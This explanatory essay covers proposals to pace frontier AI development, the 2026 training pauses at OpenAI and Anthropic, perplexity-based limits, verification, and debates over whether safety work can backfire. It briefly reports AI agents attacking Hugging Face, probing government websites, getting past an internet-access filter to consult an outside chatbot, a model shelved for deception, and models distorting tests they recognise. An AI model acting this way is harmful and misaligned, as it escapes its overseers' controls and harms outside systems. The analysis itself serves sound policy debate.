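If safety research and law can't keep up with AI, developers could slow down until both catch up. This is pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without necessarily stopping them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when the idea first attracted wide attention, because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying their alignment risks would, in Amodei's view, have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a lot about how training goes wrong from today's models. He believes a slowdown that gave them an extra year or two to work on alignment before models became critically capable could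 greatly reduce the risk.

Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists four uses for the time gained by slowing down: operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing. In July, a few more weeks of work on operational excellence might have let OpenAI notice that many tasks in its hacking test were impossible, or close the gaps through which its agents reached the internet.

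### The arguments over slowing down

In her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*, Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, argued against the claim that slowing AI is impossible. She pointed out that people have slowed or given up many valuable technologies. She also argued that slowing AI doesn't require a world government, because funders, researchers and legislators can each slow it a little. In her view, an arms race makes sense only if the prize is worth winning. If advanced AI would probably kill whoever built it, a country would do better to stay out of the race even if its rival kept going. Grace also found it odd that people who hoped to design a perfectly safe superintelligence dismissed slowing down as too ambitious.

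Her point about arms races persuades only those who already think the danger is great. The point that slowing comes in degrees is stronger. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that developers might collectively agree to limit the growth of AI's capabilities. According to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*, they also said that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. These views are compatible, since limiting the pace of a handful of companies requires far less surveillance than a permanent worldwide ban.

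One objection to slowing down is that it could lead to a sudden jump later. Suppose the compute available for the largest training run triples every year, and developers stop training for a year while factories keep making chips. The first run after the pause could be three times as large as the last one before it, and developers would skip the intermediate models that they might have learned from. However, they would end up no further ahead than if they had never paused. A rule that let training runs grow only gradually after the pause would prevent the jump. The jump could also be smaller than in this example, because companies with no better models to sell would have less money to buy chips.

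Another objection to a delay is that sick people can't wait. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If faster AI progress could save a tenth of them, a one-year delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. But there are about 8 billion people, so a delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points would prevent more deaths on average than it caused. That threshold is low if the delay really makes AI safer. People could also keep using existing models for medical research during the delay.

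A delay could make AI more dangerous, though, if cautious developers lost ground to careless ones. Rules that apply to every company would solve this problem within one country. How long a country can delay without falling behind foreign developers depends on its lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He also says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The year or two he hopes for is longer than that lead, so it would probably require either an agreement with China or measures that slow Chinese developers too, both of which he supports.

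### From a statement to a training delay

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The signatories warned that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI progress, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally.

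The first pauses followed an accident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 18 August, a month after the attack, OpenAI announced that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack had also alarmed him, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would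 agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding models from the public would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

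Altman soon set out his own version of pacing, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He wrote that it meant accepting slower progress than would otherwise be possible, but not stopping. OpenAI had begun to write safety cases, which are explicit arguments that an activity is safe, before reinforcement learning runs that it expected to make a model much more capable. Altman also saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption before acting. Amodei thinks some kinds of coordination need government support, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce can look like a cartel.

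Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recalls that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the plan within hours, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented and Washington called it a hoax. Axios reported that President Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubted that the industry should regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

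OpenAI's second pause was broader than its first. According to the Press Trust of India, on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. The Associated Press also linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

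At least part of this pause has almost certainly ended. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November and could hardly have done so without evaluating the model. On 30 November its leaders wrote about the pause in the past tense, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But OpenAI does not appear to have announced when it resumed training, so outsiders can't say exactly how long the pause lasted.

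### The proposals of 30 November

In his second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January so that it could better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Parekh lists other steps that Anthropic is taking voluntarily. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment and security work, on top of the dozens who had already moved.

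Amodei also wants Congress to regulate companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles:

1. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, and the authorities could block a model's release, internal use or training if the risk was unacceptable.
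3. Companies would have to admit independent evaluators with employee-like access.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait.
5. Authorities could block the training or use of models that reached a certain level of capability without matching safety and security.

States could pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed the rules.

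A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits in an essay on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. They argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and "as human capabilities grow", according to the essay, which Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes at length. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

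The proposals differ mainly in who would decide. Amodei wants a law, whereas Altman and Brockman rely on standards agreed between companies. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. This gap is serious because they also complain that OpenAI has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

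### Limiting AI's work on its successors

To limit the pace of frontier AI, regulators need something to measure. They could limit compute, but better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit. They could instead limit models' capabilities, as measured by tests. Capabilities are more closely tied to the danger, but models that recognise tests can distort the results, and tests go out of date.

Amodei's waiting period would limit the use of AI in AI research. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. The waiting period would also give people time to study a new model before it helped build the next one.

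Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that Anthropic's 14-day wait is far too short. He compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop but only slows from 90 km/h to 85. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude will follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. With a 14-day wait for each, the total delay would be 84 days.

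The real delay would be shorter still, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If the new model would let them work twice as fast as the old one, they lose only seven days of progress in a 14-day wait. In general:

delay = length of wait × (1 − old speed / new speed)

A 90-day wait would delay research by 45 days if the new model doubled the speed of research, and by 81 days if it made research ten times as fast. The rule therefore slows developers most when a new model would speed them up most, as a rule for controlling the pace should. If each of six generations doubled the speed, Anthropic's 14-day waits would add 42 days in total. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add about six to nine months, still less than the year or two Amodei hoped for in September.

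Companies might also get around the rule by improving their models in many small steps, so that no single version counts as much more capable than the last. The exemption for safety research is another weak point, because some research could make a model both safer and more capable, such as a better method for training it to follow instructions. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.

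### Perplexity as a yardstick

Pachocki has proposed a different measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose that for three successive tokens, a model gave the correct one a probability of 50%, 25% and 80%. The product of these is 0.1, and its cube root, about 0.46, is the model's typical probability for the correct token. Perplexity is 1 divided by this number, or about 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose between 2.15 equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is the natural logarithm of perplexity, here about 0.77, and lower values of both mean better predictions.

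OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which Pachocki published on 22 November, gives the log-perplexities in the table below. The other two columns of numbers follow from them if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
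| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Possible future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% | Unknown |

Some news reports muddled these figures. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) gives OpenAI's numbers correctly but calls them perplexity scores, which they can't be, because perplexity is never below 1.

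Pachocki argues that major new abilities have appeared as this number fell, although nobody knew in advance which ones would appear at which level. He expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70. He also thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could produce so many improvements to pretraining so quickly that work on alignment and monitoring couldn't keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor models better. As an example of such progress, he gives a successor to reading a model's chain of thought. But he doesn't say what the first limit should be. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he also doesn't specify how anyone would measure or verify the required progress.

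Pachocki concedes that perplexity has several weaknesses. Companies train and test their models on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It also leaves out improvements made after pretraining, including chain-of-thought reasoning, which has made models far more capable. That omission is large. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's own chart, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Under a limit based on perplexity alone, those years would have counted as hardly any progress.

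The fourth weakness is that nobody knows the lowest possible log-perplexity, so it is unclear how large an advance a given improvement represents. Text is never completely predictable, so even a perfect model would have some log-perplexity left. A drop from 0.8 to 0.7 eliminates half of a model's avoidable error if the minimum is 0.6, but only a fifth if the minimum is 0.3.

OpenAI measured these scores on its internal code, which outsiders can't normally inspect. However, HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026) reports that Microsoft tested one of its own models on OpenAI's dataset and got 0.819. Companies can evidently compare scores if they share a test, but they would have to make sure nobody trained on it. An independent body could keep the text secret and run the tests itself.

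Perplexity is also a poor way to measure how much smarter than people a model is, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. In a 2022 experiment, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models of the time, which were obviously not superintelligent. Perplexity is more useful as a warning that a model may have abilities nobody has tested yet.

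### Who could check?

Chip records could reveal a large hidden training run. A run that needs 100,000 chips for 100 days uses 10 million chip-days. If inspectors can account for all but 20,000 of a company's chips, a secret run of that size on the remaining chips would take 500 days. The records are less useful for detecting reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does for customers. Companies have these records, and governments collect some of them for export controls, but there is no international register of chips to check them against.

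Inspectors could also visit a company, interview its staff and examine its logs. METR has done this at Anthropic and OpenAI, but only by invitation. The European Commission can evaluate models itself, though its authority over models not yet on the market is doubtful. No government is known to inspect frontier training runs routinely.

Embedded evaluators are independent experts who check a company's safety practices from inside, with access like an employee's. They could confirm when a training run started, or whether researchers had used a new model during its waiting period. Amodei says in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to admit them. But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second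 Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. Those supervisors have legal powers, whereas an AI company can ask outsiders it has invited in to leave. Legal powers also have to be used in time. Supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but didn't make the bank fix them quickly enough. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, raises the opposite concern. He thinks Amodei has said too little about who would control the officials who could shut down an AI, and that costly rules would protect today's leading companies.

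### What the pauses show

Leading developers can evidently slow some of their work without a law forcing them to. Anthropic's delay is hard for outsiders to verify because only the company knows its original schedule. But Tech Trenches found some indirect evidence. Anthropic had already stated in a prospectus filed on 26 October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights against theft. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. The filing date also means that Anthropic made at least part of the decision well before it announced the delay to the public in November.

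Companies kept releasing new models despite the pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that questioned how the companies' calls to slow down affected their actions. A company can delay its next training run and still sell models it has already trained, so continued releases don't prove that the companies were insincere. But customers have seen little sign of a slowdown so far.

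The delays are also short compared with the recent acceleration. At the doubled speed that METR estimated, Anthropic could stop completely for six weeks and still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92. Anthropic is also continuing its small-scale research. Better methods from that research could go into the model it starts training in January, so a six-week delay in pretraining may delay new capabilities by less than six weeks.

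It is hard to tell how much the pauses hurt the companies. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost". Amodei calls six weeks substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up a large part of its lead by holding Mythos back from February to June. Investors don't seem to have minded the latest delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion. But Tech Trenches notes that a major index provider was adding the shares that day, which forced index funds to buy them, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the announcement.

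Anthropic can benefit from a reputation for caution, and Amodei says so openly. He calls this a "race to the top", in which a company's good practices attract staff and customers until its rivals copy them. OpenAI copied the promise to admit evaluators within a day, which is some evidence for his theory, but nobody has matched the more expensive step of postponing a model's pretraining without an accident to prompt it.

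The five principles depend on politicians as well as companies. Parekh describes November's midterm elections as a blue wave, so the next Congress may be more willing to regulate AI. But Trump opposes slowing down, and if he vetoed a speed limit, overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

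## Is it worth trying to steer when the attempt may fail or backfire?

A campaign for a speed limit on AI could spend years on a bill that a president then vetoes. It could also succeed and make things worse, for example by handing the lead to a less careful developer. People who try anyway usually argue that the stakes are very large and their influence is unlikely to be exactly zero, so they don't need to be confident of success.

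People who try to steer AI don't need to be pessimistic about it, just as homeowners don't need to expect a fire to buy fire insurance. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, thinks AI will probably turn out well even if people handle it badly, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025). In his view, much of the policy response to COVID-19 made little sense, but vaccines arrived quickly and greatly reduced the danger. He still thinks people are taking far more risk with AI than they should.

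The weak point of the argument is the claim about influence, because an influence that isn't zero can still be harmful.

### How much depends on the odds

Suppose a project has a 55% chance of cutting the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected cut is 0.55 × 0.1 − 0.45 × 0.1, or 0.01 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives on average. If the odds were reversed, the project would result in 800,000 more deaths on average.

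At 51%, the project would still save an expected 160,000 lives. If it costs $100 million, and a good malaria charity can save a life for $5,000, the charity would save 20,000 lives with the same money. The AI project does better if its chance of helping is above 50.125%. Researchers have tested bed nets in large trials, but nobody has measured the AI project's odds or the size of its effect. No one can tell a 50.1% chance of helping from a 50.2% chance, yet the charity is the better choice in the first case and the AI project in the second.

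A project that is more likely to help than to backfire can still make things worse on average if it would do more harm by backfiring than good by helping. If the project cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points when it helps but raises it by 0.15 points when it backfires, then even with a 55% chance of helping, it causes a million deaths on average.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* compares problems by three factors. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Neglectedness depends on how few people or dollars are already going toward the problem. Solvability (roughly, tractability) is the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Multiplying the three gives the good that one extra person or dollar would do.

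Suppose completely solving the problem of AI risk would lower the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points. If 10,000 people work on it, and doubling their number would solve 1% of the problem, the newcomers would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 8 million lives on average, or 800 per newcomer. If doubling would solve only 0.1% of the problem, each newcomer would save 80 lives on average.

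Whether steering AI is worth attempting depends mostly on tractability. People who accept that AI could kill everyone already agree that the scale of the problem is enormous, and they can roughly count who is working on it. Estimating tractability requires a forecast, and 80,000 Hours considers it typically the hardest factor to score. Its example is ageing, which contributes to almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Few institutes study how to prevent ageing, but many scientists think prevention is very hard, which is a major reason not to work on it now.

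Tractability is also the factor that can be negative, since work on a problem can make it worse. 80,000 Hours scores tractability, which it calls solvability, on a logarithmic scale where two more points mean ten times as much. The lowest score is 0, which means that doubling the effort would solve 0.01% of the problem. Negative numbers have no logarithm, so the scale has no score for harmful work, and anyone who uses it has already assumed that the work helps. Qureshi's claim that work on AI's challenges is tractable therefore needs much more evidence than the claim that it is neglected.

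*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives too much weight to neglectedness. The usual defence of favouring neglected problems is that people take the best opportunities first, so later effort achieves less. If each doubling of effort achieves about as much as the last, an extra person among 10,000 achieves only a hundredth as much as an extra person among 100. But some efforts achieve little until they are large. A treaty on superintelligence, for example, might not work until every major power has signed it.

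Karnofsky thinks some pessimists believe that all AI safety work brings no benefit until it crosses a critical threshold. Even then, small contributions aren't necessarily worthless. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 1,000 units of work, each unit has a 0.1% chance of being the one that reaches it. But if the threshold requires more work than people will ever do, that chance is zero.

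### Safety work that may have sped up AI

Some well-known efforts to make AI safer may have accelerated its development. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* points out that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate general AI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a fierce critic, but Yudkowsky did introduce DeepMind's founders to an important early investor.

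Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because they feared that Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, would control the technology. Karnofsky's grant-making organisation, Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million, and he discusses that decision in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. OpenAI's 2018 charter warned against a competitive race that left no time for safety precautions. Four years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks, and Microsoft invested billions more in OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance.

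Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a company more focused on safety. They trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and initially kept it for safety research. After ChatGPT came out, they released Claude too, and the two companies now compete with each other and with Google.

Alignment techniques have also made AI more useful to customers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training on human preferences partly as a step toward safer AI. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI then used the same method for ChatGPT. *Are AI risks tractable?* (defun, 2024) cites this research as a reason to worry that safety projects could do harm rather than merely fail.

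Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, has replied that companies could have got much of the commercial benefit from simpler methods, such as training on good examples. He also thought researchers needed the technique before they could study harder alignment problems. Both points are plausible. If developers would have found within a year another way to make chatbots useful, the research brought chatbots forward by at most a year.

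### The founders' defence

Anthropic's leaders argue that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it's better to have careful companies at the frontier than to leave it to careless ones. In his interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky adds that some rivals would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down or left. He imagines them celebrating a better chance of winning and an easier time hiring people who want to be at the frontier.

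He accepts that this defence depends on "exporting", his term for getting other companies or legislators to adopt Anthropic's safety practices. One careful company achieves little if the others ignore it. Suppose founding such a company adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe by speeding up the race, but its practices would cut the risk by 1 point if rivals copied them. Then founding it lowers the risk on average only if the chance of rivals copying them is above 50%.

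Some evidence suggests that AI companies copy each other's safety policies. Within eight months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar documents. But publishing a policy is easy, and Anthropic has since dropped its own promise to pause.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without these companies. Google already had a capable chatbot that it hadn't released, and might have released it a year later or kept it internal for much longer. Karnofsky has worked with both companies, and his family ties to Anthropic give him a strong interest in the answer. Critics who left the industry or never joined it also have reputations to protect.

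*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), by Luc Brinkman and others, describes how a project can have users, citations and funding and still do no good. A start-up that makes nothing useful eventually runs out of customers, but the people running a safety project that makes catastrophe slightly more likely may never find out, and their funders may praise the project for years.

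### Other ways to do harm

Even safety research that doesn't involve founding a company can backfire. *Quotes*, a collection of recent warnings on the subject, includes an argument by Wei Dai, a computer scientist, that company leaders are unlikely to release a model with an obvious fault, so fixing that fault may lead them to release the model sooner, leaving less time to find hidden ones. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because tests had revealed deceptive behaviour. If somebody had removed only the behaviour found in the tests, customers might have received a model that was still deceptive in other situations.

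Dai's argument doesn't apply to every obvious fault, since some would do serious damage on their own and working on them may expose deeper faults. The argument is strongest for fixes that make a model look safe without revealing why it went wrong.

Efforts to reduce one danger can also increase another. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, points out in the same collection that a few AI companies would be easier to regulate than many, but would leave very few people in control of a very powerful technology. Suppose a law limiting frontier AI to two companies cuts the risk of people losing control of AI by a tenth, but adds one percentage point to the risk that a small group seizes power. The law is well worth it to someone who puts the risk of losing control at 50%, since it cuts that risk by 5 points, but if the risk is only 0.1%, the cut is just 0.01 points. Wiblin notes that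 equally well-informed people hold both estimates.

Karnofsky says his own chance of doing good is worse than 51 to 49, because whenever he reconsiders a project he thinks of new ways it might help or hurt. He means effects on humanity's whole future, over billions of years. He is more willing to accept odds of 60 to 40 for someone with a narrower goal.

He is also more confident about many projects together than about any one of them. Suppose each project has a 51% chance of doing a fixed amount of good and a 49% chance of doing the same amount of harm. If their results are independent, 101 projects have a 58% chance of doing more good than harm in total, and 10,001 projects have a 98% chance. But if all of them depend on one assumption that has a 51% chance of being right, the chance stays at 51% no matter how many projects there are. A funder therefore gains more from supporting people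 who disagree about how AI works than from supporting many versions of one idea.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Steering a technology becomes harder while people wait to learn which attempts help. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time they know, it has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive.

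Leaded petrol is a good example of the second half of the dilemma. American companies began selling it in 1923. By the 1970s, when governments started to restrict it, refineries and car engines depended on it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. Leaded petrol fits the first half less well, because doctors warned about lead poisoning in the 1920s. Officials could have learned more at the time if they had insisted on independent research.

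Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can correct, looking for signs of error, and preferring technologies and policies that are easy to change and take effect quickly. Suppose a permanent rule gains 10 points if it is right and loses 20 if it is wrong. A temporary version gains only 8 points if right, because companies take it less seriously, but loses only 4 if wrong, because it soon expires. With a 60% chance of being right, the permanent rule loses 2 points on average and the temporary one gains 3.2.

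Karnofsky sees a political problem with giving a government options, because nobody knows who will be in power later or how they will use them. A power to shut down dangerous data centres could help one president stop a rogue AI, but another could use it to silence a company that had criticised him. The power therefore needs limits, as the technology does. A legislature could make the power expire every two years and require a court to approve each use.

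It also fails against errors that people can't survive, such as building the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Someone who thinks such an error is likely should want to decide about superintelligence in advance, even with poor information. Collingridge's own reasoning supports this, since going ahead would be much harder to reverse than waiting.

### Does fate make the effort pointless?

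Ancient philosophers knew an argument against trying anything, which they called the idle argument. In Cicero's version, if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't in either case. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. A modern version would be that AI will turn out well or badly whatever anyone does.

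Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected this argument because some events are fated together. If Laius is fated to have a son, he is also fated to sleep with a woman. Likewise, a patient may be fated to recover by calling a doctor. A future can be settled in advance and still depend on what people do, because their actions are among its causes.

This reply refutes the argument from fate, but some outcomes don't depend on a given action. The world would have had cheap aluminium even if Charles Martin Hall had chosen another career. Barnett and colleagues defend their determinism with evidence of this kind, so anyone who wants to steer AI has to answer them with evidence about what competitors would do.

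Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that influential people's belief that technology drives history "has real consequences". In the stag hunt described earlier, a developer does better to slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to slow down too. If an essay on the inevitability of AI lowers both developers' estimates from 60% to 40%, they will both race, which will make the essay look correct.

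A determinist can correctly answer that beliefs matter much less when racing is a developer's best choice whatever its rival does. But the determinist then has to show that developers are in that situation, and can't use the race itself as proof.

Warnings can also set off the race feared by the people who give them, as Technology and Society argues. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that a powerful new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium. Germany never made a sustained effort to build the bomb, and Einstein came to regret signing. But the letter probably had less effect than this account suggests. Roosevelt's uranium committee spent little at first, and the American programme grew large only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was practical.

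Some founders of AI companies read warnings about superintelligence and concluded that they should build it first. A warning is less likely to have this effect if it focuses on how people could lose control of the technology rather than on how much power it would give whoever built it first.

### Cluelessness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves examines the deeper worry that we can't know whether any action makes the world better overall. If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds. That can change which sperm fertilises an egg, and so which child is born, and one of that child's descendants might become a dictator. These effects don't shrink with time, and Greaves shows that they are very unlikely to actually cancel out.

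But she thinks we can ignore them when we decide what to do. Refusing to help the old lady could produce a dictator just as easily as helping her, so the two possibilities cancel out in the expected value, a situation she calls simple cluelessness.

Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when we have reasons to expect both large indirect benefits and large indirect harms, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Bed nets save children from malaria, which also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it's bad. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments don't mirror each other, so we can't assume they cancel. Alignment research is in the same position if it might either prevent an AI takeover or give a dictator an obedient army.

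We can describe such a case with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If we know only that the project in the earlier example has a 45% to 55% chance of helping, its expected effect ranges from 800,000 lives lost to 800,000 saved. Greaves considers three rules. One permits both going ahead and refraining, one permits neither, and under the third it is indeterminate which is permitted. She finds the third most promising because it explains why the choice feels so uncomfortable, but none of the rules helps us choose.

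Brinkman and colleagues write that Jesse Clifton resigned as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, in 2025 over similar worries. *Quotes* doubts that anyone can say whether a project to reduce AI risk is good or bad in expectation without making an arbitrary judgement. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails, which would make the problem worse than she thinks.

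The best reply is that doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem, because leaving AI to its present developers also has enormous effects that we can't foresee. Greaves herself observes that people face complex cluelessness when they choose a degree or decide whether to have children or vote for higher taxes, and most of them manage to decide. She suggests that either we worry too much about it when giving to charity, or she hasn't yet found the real source of the discomfort.

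We also know more about the near future than about the distant one. Wiblin thinks it is reasonable to give odds of about 60 to 40 that safety work will look worthwhile 20 to 50 years from now. Someone who cares about the people alive today can act on that estimate. It is less useful to someone who counts every future life equally, because for them the unknown effects in later centuries could easily outweigh everything we can predict.

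### Vast stakes and tiny probabilities

Some arguments for steering AI rely on the huge number of people who might live in the future. Bostrom, for example, uses a figure of 10¹⁶ future lives. With that many lives at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives on average, so almost any effort would seem worthwhile.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that such calculations usually leave out later risks. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he uses a simple model in which each century is worth the same amount, v, and humanity has the same chance, r, of dying out in each one. The expected value of the future is then:

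V = v × (1 − r) / r

If existential risk is 20% in every century, the expected value of the future is 4 centuries' worth. Eliminating only this century's risk raises that to 5. If the risk is 1% per century, doing so raises the value from 99 centuries' worth to 100. The gain is one century's worth in both cases, because people saved from this century's dangers still have to survive the next century's. Believing that the risk is very high therefore isn't enough to show that reducing it has astronomical value.

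The usual reply is that we live in an unusually dangerous period. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each later one, removing this century's risk raises the expected value of the future from 8,000 centuries to 10,000. Well-aligned AI might make later centuries that safe, for example by preventing wars and pandemics. Thorstad thinks people who claim that risk will fall this far and stay low need much stronger evidence, and he is right that they rarely provide it.

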